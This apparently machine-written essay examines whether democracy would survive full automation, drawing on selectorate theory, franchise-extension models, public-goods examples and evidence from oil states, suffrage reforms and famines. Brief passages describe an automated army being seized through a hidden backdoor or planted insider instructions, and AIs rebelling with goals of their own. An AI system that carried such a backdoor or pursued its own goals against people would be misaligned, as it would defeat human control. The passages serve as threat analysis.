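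Suppose cash is the only reward, and supporters value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. If the 1,000 supporters come from a nobility of 2,000, a defector has a 50% chance of a lasting place among the new leader's supporters, and the current leader must pay each supporter about $182,000 a year. If they come from a ruling party of 100,000, the chance is 1%, and the leader can pay each supporter about $101,000 and keep almost $900 million. Giving more people a nominal say can therefore strengthen a dictator, because it makes each supporter easier to replace. Ordinary people benefit when the leader needs the support of many of them at once.

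Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, use a related model to predict that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in office, while private rewards such as opportunities for corruption make up a larger share of what supporters receive. Their data fit the prediction. This is a reason to worry about rulers who might live for centuries, though the data include no such rulers.

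### When officials and soldiers are machines

The $1 billion example doesn't depend on anyone having a job. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for the logic to fail in the far future, since democratic leaders would still have to satisfy a large coalition to win re-election. They are right as long as a leader who loses an election also loses office. If a machine army obeys whoever wins the vote, the winning coalition is still about half the voters.

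However, leaders also depend on people between elections. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits soldiers and police, because those soldiers and police may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Machines that replaced them would have no relatives among the people they were used against. If the machines obeyed the leader personally, the winning coalition could shrink to the few people able to change their instructions.

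Those people do not have to hold office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that someone could seize an automated army through a hidden backdoor, a cyber-attack or instructions planted by an insider. If ten people shared control of the machines, the $1 billion budget would come to $100 million each. Everyone else would get only the public goods those ten happened to want.

Automation also removes an economic reason to treat people well. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, even a dictator provides some public goods, because healthy, well-informed people produce more and so pay more tax. Income from machines would weaken this incentive, as oil revenue does in rentier states. A dictator would still want reliable electricity for the machines, but would have no financial reason to pay for schools or hospitals.

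Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise a revolt. A leader who fears a revolt can cut these freedoms to make organising harder, or provide more public goods so that fewer people want to revolt. In one numerical example from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, leaders with fewer than 39 essential supporters face no serious threat because their unhappy subjects can't organise. Leaders with more than 662 face none because their subjects are fairly content. Between 39 and 662 supporters, leaders with fewer than 494 cut public goods and those with more expand them.

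Only the pattern in these numbers matters. When a leader with a small coalition receives more income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, people have more reason to rebel, and the leader usually responds by cutting public goods further. A leader with a large coalition spends much of the same income on public goods. Income from machines would therefore tend to make life better in a working democracy and worse in a dictatorship.

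Leaders would also prefer a smaller coalition, but its members usually resist because they don't know who would be thrown out. Saddam Hussein overcame this resistance in July 1979 by reading out the names of 68 supposed plotters at a party meeting. Guards took them away, and the rest cheered. A leader with obedient machines might not need the guards and cheering party members that Saddam still needed.

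### A promise the rich cannot make

If small coalitions suit leaders so well, it is puzzling that any ruling group has ever shared power. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers the explanation that Garfinkel used in his argument about democracy's future. It models a repeated game between a poor majority and a rich elite that governs at the start.

At the start of each year, both sides learn whether the poor are able to revolt. The elite then either gives everyone the vote or keeps power and sets the tax rate itself. Next, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they choose the tax rate, and the government shares the revenue equally among everyone.

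In an invented example of the game, 80 poor people have annual incomes of 10 each and 20 rich people have annual incomes of 160 each. Taxes above 50% would raise nothing, because everyone would move their capital into activities that the state can't tax. A 50% tax leaves each poor person with 25 and each rich person with 100. A revolt destroys 60% of the economy and gives the rest to the poor, which leaves each poor person with 20 and the rich with nothing.

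Both sides would be better off with a permanent 50% tax than with a revolt. But if the elite stays in power, it can't commit to keep paying, because it has no reason to once the danger passes, and the poor know this. Suppose a revolt is possible in only one year in five. If the poor accept a payment now, they get 25 this year, but only 13 a year on average afterwards (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10). Unless they care very little about the future, they'll prefer to revolt and get 20 a year.

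The vote solves this problem because the poor can keep setting the tax after they have lost the ability to revolt. The elite gives up more than it would through occasional payments, but it avoids losing everything. When Earl Grey introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, he told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

A more frequent threat of revolt can make democracy less likely. If the poor can revolt nearly every year, the elite will have to pay them nearly every year, so the poor can believe its promise of future payments even without the vote. In the example, if people again value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, payments alone prevent a revolt once it is possible in more than about 63% of years. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, with its powerful socialist party, built a welfare state without giving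 the poor real political power.

The game treats all the poor as one player. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this prevents rulers from buying off only some of them. Paying ten police officers generously may be cheaper than sharing income with 80 people. If machines did the policing, rulers wouldn't need even those ten officers.

### If nobody can revolt

If a revolt is never possible, the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's game never taxes itself or extends the vote. The income of the poor in the example would stay at 10 a year. Under full automation they would lose most of that, because it comes largely from their work.

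This result applies to countries where a small elite already rules. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it, though they acknowledge that coups happen. Their game therefore gives a reason to think that a fully automated dictatorship would never become a democracy, but it doesn't show whether an existing democracy would survive automation.

In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model an economy in which workers live on wages and a separate class owns all the capital. The larger capital's share of income, the more likely workers are to revolt successfully and confiscate everything. A state that serves the owners can limit automation, provide public goods that workers would lose by revolting, or pay for repression.

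If limiting automation is the state's only option, it chooses the level that gives workers the highest total wages, even though it cares only about the owners. Beyond that level, the owners' extra profits don't make up for the greater risk of losing everything. Acemoglu and colleagues recall that the Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly rewarded an engineer for a cheap way of moving columns but refused to use it because the poor needed the work.

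Sharing income lets the state allow more automation, but sharing becomes more expensive as wages fall. Workers with good wages have a lot to lose by revolting. As wages disappear, public goods have to provide more of the incentive not to revolt. If a worker values a dollar of public spending as much as three dollars of wages, the best tax rate for the owners rises from 37.5% when wages make up 60% of national income to 50% when they make up almost none.

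Repression costs a fixed share of output in the model, however much work machines do. When wages have almost vanished, sharing leaves the owners with at most half of output, even if it removes nearly all risk of revolt. If repression cost 20% of output and failed 5% of the time, the owners would keep 76% on average (0.8 × 0.95). Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the owners will eventually turn to repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, the growth of capital eventually leads them to support a coup.

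This result depends on the fixed cost of repression, which the model may set too high for an automated state, since machines could make surveillance and policing cheaper. It depends just as much on the strict division between workers and owners. If most citizens owned a substantial share of the machines, a revolt that confiscated capital would take their own property, and a coup would have far fewer natural supporters. The model therefore gives strong reason to worry about concentrated ownership, but its results may not apply to every automated economy.

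Goldstein and Salib doubt that revolt will become impossible. New technology may help states detect rebels, but it may also give ordinary citizens cheap and very destructive weapons, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested. Rulers might then have more to fear than they do now, and democracy would be more valuable as a way to settle disputes peacefully. Goldstein and Salib add that AIs may have goals of their own and, if poor, might demand taxes and transfers, as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's game.

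Neither a weapon that one person could build nor a rebellion by AIs would offer people much protection. The poor in the game can bargain because they act together and stop threatening the elite when they get the vote. Such a weapon would give power to the most reckless citizens, whom no tax policy could satisfy, and governments would probably respond with more surveillance. Rebellious AIs would bargain for themselves, and the concessions they won might not extend to humans.

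Goldstein and Salib have a better argument about countries that are already democratic. If one company owned all the AI labour, a majority could easily vote to tax it heavily or confiscate it, because very few voters would lose. Economic growth would slow, but the leader would still have plenty of money to win votes with public and private goods. They think such a system would be stable as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the wealth.

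Such a company's vulnerability would also give its owners a motive for a coup. They could ignore a vote to tax them if the company, rather than the elected government, controlled the machines that enforced the law. Majorities that want to keep their power to tax therefore need to secure control of the police and army before they depend on a few owners for their income.

### A million galaxies

The voters in these models want money or services for themselves. People also want moral public goods, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but each would rather others paid for them. Forethought notes that the economist Milton Friedman described this problem in 1962. He disliked seeing poverty and was just as glad to see it relieved with someone else's money as with his own. People might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did.

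Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and co-author Taylor developed this idea for Forethought in February 2026. They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with a shared good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and values two galaxies of either kind twice as much as one.

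If the owners act separately, they all choose simulations, and each gets a value of 1. If they all choose the shared good, they get a million galaxies of it, each worth 1/1,000 to every owner, so each owner gets a value of 1,000. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they are as selfish as before.

But each owner would do slightly better by letting the others contribute. If everyone else chose the shared good, an owner who kept a galaxy for simulations would get almost 1,001 instead of 1,000. Since all the owners have the same incentive, they may all end up with 1.

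A vote on a compulsory tax removes the temptation to free-ride, because the tax takes everyone's galaxy or nobody's. Each owner gets 1,000 if the tax passes and 1 if it fails. This result depends on the group being large. With only 500 owners, the shared good would be worth 0.5 to each of them if they all funded it, so they would vote to keep their simulations.

### Why a dictator does worse

A second example from Forethought adds basic needs such as food and shelter, and compares voters with a dictator. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend. Each person's wellbeing is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*, where *x* is their spending on basic needs, *y* is their spending on private projects such as simulations, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Because of the square root, each extra dollar spent on basic needs adds less wellbeing than the one before.

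| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator with all the money | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The dictator spends $400 on basic needs, the point at which another dollar would be worth just as much if spent on private projects. The dictator spends the rest on those projects, because a dollar spent on them is worth 5 billion times as much to the dictator as a dollar spent on the shared good. People acting separately likewise spend $400 each on basic needs and $9,600 each on private projects.

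When everyone agrees to pay one more dollar, spending on the shared good rises by $10 billion. This adds 0.05 to each person's wellbeing, twice as much as another dollar spent on private projects would. Everyone therefore spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good, and each person's wellbeing rises from 260 to 505.

This is why Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax. Spreading wealth is not enough by itself, because 10 billion separate owners would fund none of the shared good. A world of millions of small independent states would have a similar problem, because each state would rely on the others to pay.

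Voluntary agreements often fail as a substitute for compulsory taxes. Suppose 1,000 people value a shared good at 1% as much as private spending. A contract takes $1 from everyone who signs, but only if at least 900 people do. If 900 sign, the $900 spent on the shared good is worth $9 to each person. But anyone who expects the contract to succeed without them would rather not sign. Forethought calculates that it would succeed about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001% as much as private spending, the chance falls to 0.001%, even though success would give each signatory $900 of value for $1.

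Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation, but one stubborn or confused person could block the whole agreement. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Social pressure can work in a village or club, but Forethought doubts that it could raise money from millions of strangers. A tax avoids these problems because it doesn't require each person's consent, but this also means it can be abused.

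Dictators do less badly if extra private spending quickly loses its value. Suppose each of 100 people has a wellbeing equal to the square root of their private spending plus a tenth of the square root of total spending on the shared good. Under Forethought's equations, people acting separately spend 0.01% of their wealth on the shared good, a dictator with all the wealth spends 1%, and people acting together spend 50%. The dictator spends a larger share than the separate owners because one person runs out of worthwhile private purchases sooner than 100 people do.

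In some cases a dictator spends more on the shared good than people acting together would. If everyone wants exactly one unit of private goods before anything else, a dictator with 2 million units can spend all but one of them on the shared good. A million citizens with the same total wealth would spend half of it on themselves. But the dictator can spend more only because everyone else has no private goods, so more of the shared good doesn't always mean a better society.

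Forethought also describes a more speculative reason a dictator might fund the shared good without any tax. The universe may contain vast numbers of distant decision-makers who reason as the dictator does. If so, the dictator's choice to fund the shared good would be evidence that many of them were doing the same, even though none could affect the others. A dictator who acted on such evidence would have a strong motive to contribute. But this depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on the dictator accepting it, so it is a poor reason to give up elections.

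### What voters share

In the example with a million galaxies, an owner votes for the tax if they care about the shared good more than a millionth as much as they care about simulations. Once everybody has passed that threshold, greater generosity doesn't change the outcome. The outcome depends on how many people want the same thing and what that thing is.

The calculation is the same if the shared goal is bad. If a million people each slightly want to see wrongdoers suffer terribly, devoting every galaxy to punishment would make each of them a thousand times better off by their own standards. Or they might agree to leave most of space untouched as a nature reserve, which Forethought considers worthless. In either case, selfish spending on happy simulations would have been better. Forethought expects such cases to be exceptions, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But the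 model can't establish that, and which shared goals are worth having is an ethical question.

Voters may also unite around something narrower than the good of everyone. In another Forethought example, 1 billion of the world's 10 billion people belong to the same nation. Each of them values a dollar spent on the nation at a hundredth of a dollar spent on themselves, and a dollar spent on the whole world at a ten-thousandth. If all 1 billion give a dollar to the nation, each of them values the result as much as $10 million spent on themselves (1 billion × 0.01). If all 10 billion people give a dollar to the world, the equivalent figure is $1 million (10 billion × 0.0001). The nationalists therefore choose to fund the nation, although everyone cares a little about the world.

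The same could happen with humanity as a whole. Human voters might agree to fill galaxies with happy humans, even if other kinds of minds could get far more joy or freedom from the same resources. Including AIs in the decision might widen what voters share, or it might leave them with less in common.

Taxes also take money from people who don't want what the majority wants. Suppose 600,000 of the million galaxy owners value the shared good and 400,000 don't. If the majority taxes everyone, each of its members gets 1,000, while each minority member's value falls from 1 to 0. If only the majority paid, its members would still get 600 each and the minority would keep its galaxies. Exempting the minority would therefore be fairer and still leave the majority far better off than with no tax, but people who value the shared good could pretend not to, to avoid paying.

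If the numbers were reversed, 400,000 people in the minority could each get 400 by funding a good together, but the majority would vote against a tax to pay for it. So under majority rule, a government can spend too much on what most people want and too little on what a large minority wants.

The assumption most at odds with present behaviour is that people give much more when their money does more good. Many seem to give a fixed share of their income instead. Forethought notes that donors rarely increase that share much when they learn that some charities are far more effective than they had thought. If everyone insisted on spending 5% on shared goods, spending would be 5% whether a dictator, separate owners or voters acting together made the decision. Generosity would matter again, because shared goods would get more funding only if people chose a larger share.

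Forethought argues that very rich people may behave differently once they have satisfied their ordinary wants. It also found that acting together either increased spending on shared goods or left it unchanged under all the kinds of preferences it checked. The thousandfold gain is therefore possible under favourable assumptions, but the more modest claim that voters lose little by being able to act together is more reliable.

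### People outside the electorate

Selectorate theory predicts that people whose support no leader needs will fare badly. Suppose a government can spend its budget on a project worth $500 to each of 10 million voters, or on one worth $450 to each voter and $10,000 to each of 5 million foreigners. The second project is worth almost $50 billion more in total. But if voters care only about themselves, a leader who chooses the second project will lose to a rival who promises the first.

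Harming outsiders can even win votes. Suppose a law would let companies overwork digital minds that can suffer. Each of a million voters would gain $100, but the harm to the minds would be equivalent to $1 billion. If none of the voters cared about digital minds, they would pass the law unanimously.

A little concern for the minds would be enough to stop the law if most voters shared that concern. A voter who counted harm to the minds at one millionth of harm to themselves would see a cost of $1,000 and a gain of $100, and vote against it. But if 40% of voters cared about the minds as much as about themselves and the other 60% didn't care at all, the law would pass easily.

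This calculation assumes that voters notice how large the harm is. People who felt equally sorry about $1 million and $1 billion of suffering might accept the law despite caring about its victims. They would also have a $100 incentive not to look closely. Letting digital minds vote would give leaders a direct reason to consider them, but animals and people not yet born can't be given the vote.

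## Historical and cross-country evidence on voters and governments

Selectorate theory predicts that a government will do more for ordinary people when it needs more of them to stay in power. Researchers can test this because many countries have gained or lost free elections since 1960, and others have extended the vote to new groups on known dates. Nearly all the evidence comes from economies that depended on their citizens' labour. A few oil states come closest to being an exception, because their governments get most of their money without much labour from their own people.

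### Growth after democratisation

Democracies are richer than dictatorships on average, but this might only mean that rich countries are more likely to become democratic. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared those that moved to or away from democracy with those that did not. It counted a country as democratic only when several ratings agreed, and identified 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it.

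Countries tend to become democratic after a slump, so some of the growth that follows is recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for this using each country's income in earlier years. They also used regional waves of democratisation, since a country whose neighbours are overthrowing dictators may do the same for reasons unrelated to its own economy. The methods gave similar estimates, with income per person 20–25% higher after 25 years than it would have been under continued dictatorship. That is a little less than one percentage point of extra growth a year.

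Later estimates are mostly smaller. *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (Eberhardt 2022) let the effect vary by country and found an average gain of about 10%. Dropping between 3% and 7% of the observations also made the original result from regional waves statistically insignificant. *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* used a survey of 165 country experts to exclude transitions caused by economic turmoil. Growth did not improve in the remaining cases.

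Ziho Park's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth*, published by the Cato Institute, offers sanctions as another explanation for democracies' faster growth. The United States and its allies often imposed sanctions on dictatorships, and once Park allowed for these, democracy's effect on growth was generally insignificant or negative. If this explanation is right, democracies grew faster because powerful countries favoured them, and voters deserve little of the credit. But this adjustment may go too far, since dictators sometimes provoke sanctions by massacring protesters, and the resulting economic harm is a consequence of dictatorship.

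Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, goes further and finds that democracy has slowed growth since 2001, partly because voters turned to populism and protectionism. The result also holds when growth is measured by satellite readings of night-time light, so dictators' inflated statistics can't explain it. However, the size of the effect is hard to believe. By Narita's figures, the difference in democracy between China and the United States would account for about 6.6 percentage points of growth a year, nearly the whole gap between the two countries' growth rates. China was also much poorer in 2001, so it had more room to catch up. Narita controls for starting income, but the method relies on historical facts such as the death rates of colonial settlers, which could affect growth in ways other than through democracy.

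Iwasaki (2026), in *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited*, combined 1,841 estimates from 98 studies and found that the average link between democracy and economic growth was positive but tiny. After allowing for other influences, democracy accounted for roughly 0.1% of the remaining differences in growth. Stanford's Democracy Action Lab sees no built-in economic advantage for democracies, though their growth tends to be steadier.

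Even the more favourable estimates might not apply under full automation. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively trace the gains to more investment, economic reform, less unrest, and better schooling and health. Schooling and health raise output mainly by making people better workers, so those gains would largely disappear if machines did the work. In a country that machines had already made rich, an extra 10% of income would also matter less than who received it.

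The evidence on distribution is less encouraging than the theory. Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of democracy on economic, human, and societal development*, reviewed research since 2010 and found that democracy improves growth, health, gender equality and peace. For inequality, poverty, corruption and education, the results were mixed or null. Narita, however, finds that democracy reduced income inequality after 2001. Voters without wages might also demand redistribution more strongly than today's voters, most of whom live in households whose earnings would be reduced by higher taxes. Still, these findings are a reason not to assume that a poor majority with the vote will get a fair share.

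### Adult health

People can value a longer life whether or not they work, so evidence on health may be more relevant to full automation than evidence on growth. In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) studied 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000. They compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had stayed autocratic, choosing the weights to match its income, education, urbanisation and child mortality before it became democratic. They also removed the effect of HIV, because foreign donors paid for much of its treatment in both democracies and autocracies.

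Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15 was 3% higher than in the comparison group. That is a little over a year and a half for someone who could otherwise expect to live another 55 years. In a wider analysis of 170 countries, Bollyky and colleagues found that a country's accumulated experience of democracy explained about 22% of the change over time in its death rate from heart and circulatory disease. For this and several other causes of death, democracy explained more of the change than national income did.

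Elections in particular seem to matter for health. When Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, the link with deaths from injuries and non-communicable diseases disappeared. Rising incomes don't seem to explain the health gains. Between 1995 and 2015, increases in democratic experience were unrelated to income per person but went along with higher government spending on health. This fits the idea that leaders who need votes pay for clinics, which doesn't require voters to be useful as workers.

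Unelected governments can also save many lives. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each added at least ten years to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016, with a great deal of foreign aid. Donors concentrated on infectious diseases and children's health, so autocrats had outside help and encouragement in those areas. Treating heart disease requires permanent hospitals and trained staff, and it attracts less aid. An automated dictatorship might provide medical care because it was cheap, but its rulers would not have to fear losing an election if they stopped.

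The sample of 15 countries may also make democracy look more beneficial than it is, because Bollyky and colleagues chose countries that remained democratic until at least 2015. Countries where democracy failed quickly might have had worse results. *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* finds that the effect on child mortality depends on the kind of movement that brought democracy about. *Linking political exposures to child and maternal health outcomes* cites evidence that vaccination fell in poorer countries as they became more democratic, probably because the state lost some of its ability to make people comply. The same review found no evidence that democracy worsened maternal and child health overall.

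### Famines and epidemics

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He explained that rulers themselves never starve, so they act quickly only if hunger threatens their hold on power. In a democracy, he argued, a free press informs rulers and the public about the hunger, and voters can punish rulers who ignore it.

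India is Sen's main example. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed about 30 million people. Local officials exaggerated the harvests, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them.

Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve because they have lost the means to buy food, even when there is enough to go round. In the Bengal famine of 1943, rural labourers' wages fell far behind the price of rice. Historians dispute how short of food Bengal was, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that case. Full automation would likewise take away most people's wages while goods were plentiful. Governments have usually prevented such famines cheaply by paying people to do public works, and an automated state could send people money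 instead.

Sen's claim is also limited to famine. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary poverty and poor health care in India killed about as many extra people every eight years as China's great famine had killed in total. Indian voters and journalists put up with these deaths, though they would never have tolerated a famine. Critics add that Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 suffered deadly food crises under elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that these countries were not functioning democracies or that the crises were not true famines, but if they dismiss every counterexample this way, the claim becomes true by definition.

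This suggests that voters are good at preventing sudden destitution but much worse at ending poverty they are used to. After automation, an elected government might never let people starve, yet leave a minority permanently poor if everyone else had become used to it.

Epidemics are a harder test because an effective response may require quick restrictions that voters dislike. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites an analysis by *The Economist* that found lower death rates in democracies during epidemics since 1960. For Covid-19, the findings conflict. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries. Excess deaths are deaths above the normal number, so they include victims who were never tested. Narita uses the same measure but finds about 22 more excess deaths per 100,000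 people for each standard deviation increase in democracy, and attributes this to weaker and narrower restrictions early on.

So the choice of measure can't explain why these two findings differ. Narita uses historical causes of democracy to try to isolate its effect, whereas the other result is a correlation. But those causes might also have influenced the age of the population or the quality of death records. One pandemic is also too little evidence to be confident either way.

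### Letting more people vote

Comparing whole countries makes it hard to separate the effect of elections from the effects of a democracy's other features. Brazil's change of voting method gives a cleaner test of how who votes affects government. Until the 1990s, Brazilians voted for legislators by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many adults could barely read, and officials had to throw out many spoiled votes. The electronic machines that replaced paper ballots let voters type a number, see the candidate's photograph and confirm their choice.

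In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic voting machines. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), the economist Thomas Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below this cut-off, which should have been alike in other ways. He found that the machines added valid votes equal to more than a tenth of turnout, mostly from less educated people. Brazil had let illiterate adults vote only since 1985, and many of their ballots had not counted before the machines were introduced.

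Fujiwara then used a difference in timing between states. Those with far more voters in large municipalities felt most of the effect four years before the others. As the machines arrived, states raised the share of their budgets spent on public health care by about a third. Less educated mothers had more check-ups during pregnancy and fewer underweight babies. Better educated mothers, who relied less on public clinics, saw no such change.

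This is awkward for Brennan's case for giving more power to the knowledgeable. The voters whose ballots counted had become less educated on average, yet policy improved for people whom politicians had neglected. The new voters could tell that their clinic was bad without understanding public finance. But the experiment provides little evidence about decisions that nobody can judge from experience, and Fujiwara did not measure everything that governments gave up to pay for health care. The result also depended on votes changing what politicians did, since recording every vote perfectly would have helped nobody if officials had ignored the winners.

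Women's suffrage in the United States supports a similar conclusion. American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. The economist Grant Miller found in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) that legislators' voting changed within about a year of each reform, and local spending on public health rose by roughly a third. Cities used the money for door-to-door campaigns in which health workers taught hygiene, and child mortality fell by 8–15%.

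States that enfranchised women early may also have been making other reforms. But the only deaths that fell were those from infectious diseases that cleanliness can prevent, which makes a general improvement in living conditions a less likely explanation.

The children who survived could not vote. They benefited because women, who had just gained the vote, cared about them, and because scientists had recently discovered how germs spread, so there was something useful to spend money on. This is one of the better historical reasons to think that an electorate can protect those outside it. It gives less hope for beings with nobody close to them among the voters, such as digital minds or chickens, because few voters may ever care about them as strongly as women cared about their own children.

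### Relief without preparation

Voters who respond to visible suffering may still neglect future dangers. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using data on disaster spending and presidential election results in American counties. The president's party won more votes where the government spent more on disaster relief, but not where it spent more on preparation.

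Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 of later damage, but the federal government spent about fifteen times as much on relief as on preparation. On average, a president who moved $1 million from relief to preparation would have prevented about $15 million of damage but lost votes.

Voters may have been less foolish than this suggests. Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed in "Preventing Prevention" (2019) that even fully rational voters might refuse to reward prevention. Voters can see a flood, but they often can't tell whether a new levee was necessary or a gift to a politician's friends. If that is why they don't reward prevention, better information about risks would help more than replacing the voters. An AI adviser might supply that information, provided voters had reason to trust the adviser.

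Dictators don't have to win elections, so in theory they could prepare for the long term, but they can also easily silence people who warn them. China's Banqiao dam collapsed in a typhoon in 1975, killing at least tens of thousands of people. Officials had built far fewer sluice gates than the hydrologist Chen Xing asked for, and had removed him from his work for his criticism. Healy and Malhotra compared American voters with an ideal, so their results don't show that any real government without voters would have prepared better.

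Still, the weakness they found matters a great deal for irreversible disasters, because voters cannot correct their mistake afterwards. Even where voters had seen earlier floods, politicians gained nothing by preparing for the next one. They probably have even less incentive to prevent a disaster with no precedent. A country that relied on human control to manage such risks would probably need institutions, such as an independent inspectorate for machine soldiers, that voters set up in advance and did not have to reward at every election.

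### Countries that live on oil

The economist Hazem Beblawi gave the standard definition of a rentier state in 1987. Such a state lives largely on rent, which is income from owning something scarce rather than producing things. The rent comes from abroad, only a few people help generate it, and the government is the main recipient. An oil kingdom that sells crude to foreigners fits this definition.

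The Gulf monarchies offer the closest evidence of how people live when a state hardly needs their work. In Qatar, citizens are about a tenth of the population. Foreigners do most of the work there and in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, while many citizens hold secure government jobs or receive other benefits. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose citizens have little political control but are mostly comfortable. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That description fits many Venezuelans in recent years, but not most Saudis or Omanis.

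This counts against the simplest prediction, that a state which doesn't need its people will let them starve. Rulers may share wealth out of religious duty, family ties or national pride, but also out of fear. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year. Saudi Arabia announced spending of around $130 billion. These measures look like the concessions that the elite makes in Acemoglu and Robinson's game when the poor can revolt. An army of obedient machines would remove much of the reason for such concessions.

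Citizens also had no secure claim to the oil money. In 2020, after oil prices fell, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15% and stopped a cost-of-living allowance for state employees. Saudi citizens could not vote the government out. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could block unpopular policies, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

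The Gulf states also show that a comfortable group of citizens can live for decades on the labour of people it excludes. Foreign workers produce much of what citizens consume but have no vote, and usually no path to citizenship. Most earn far less than citizens, and some have died working in extreme heat. If AIs had interests of their own, human voters might treat them similarly, though it is hard to tell how much the treatment of foreign workers reflects citizens' attitudes rather than rulers' decisions.

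Alaska shares oil money under a government that voters can remove. Its voters created a permanent fund in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help close a budget deficit. He gave up his campaign for re-election two years later, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising a much larger dividend. Walker also had other political problems. The legislature has since repeatedly paid less than the original formula would give, but it has paid a dividend every year.

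Once in office, Dunleavy cut the state university's funding sharply, then agreed to a smaller cut. Voters can easily notice and defend a cash payment, while the benefits of a university are spread out and slow to appear. Elections therefore seem able to sustain a basic income, though not always at its full size, and perhaps with less spending on public goods. This is the reverse of selectorate theory's prediction that leaders with large coalitions favour public goods. Voters who lived entirely on such payments might defend them even more fiercely. But Alaska is a poor model of full automation in that the dividend only supplements wages, and the federal government, which commands the army, is funded mainly by taxes on people's work.

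Norway has kept both its oil wealth and its democracy. It had universal suffrage by 1913 and discovered its large oil fields only in 1969. The state taxes oil profits at 78%, invests its oil income abroad and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so the government still depends on them. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can manage a huge unearned income sensibly, but only weak evidence about what would happen if almost all of the country's income were unearned.

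### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

A few countries can illustrate nearly any theory about oil, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and religion. He suggested that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more police. He also suggested that oil can make a country rich without the education and skilled work that help people organise.

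Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that Ross was mostly comparing different countries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), they followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to depend more on oil and minerals. They found that countries generally did not, and that some became more democratic.

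Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that the effect had changed over time. Before the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and the price of oil rose steeply. When Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis for the years after about 1980, oil did appear to hold democracy back. Choosing a dividing date after seeing the data makes a result less convincing, but Andersen and Ross had a good historical reason for this one.

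If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became dangerous to democracy when rulers gained direct control of the money. Oil also seems to have done more to keep existing dictators in power than to destroy well-established democracies. Another explanation, which von Knebel mentions, is that owners who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters who want to tax it. Nobody can move an oil field, so whoever controls one has a strong reason to resist elections.

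### Would taxes on AI work like oil revenue?

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a warning about governments that live on taxes from AI profits. They add that redistribution could make the problem worse. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic power over them while they lose economic power over it.

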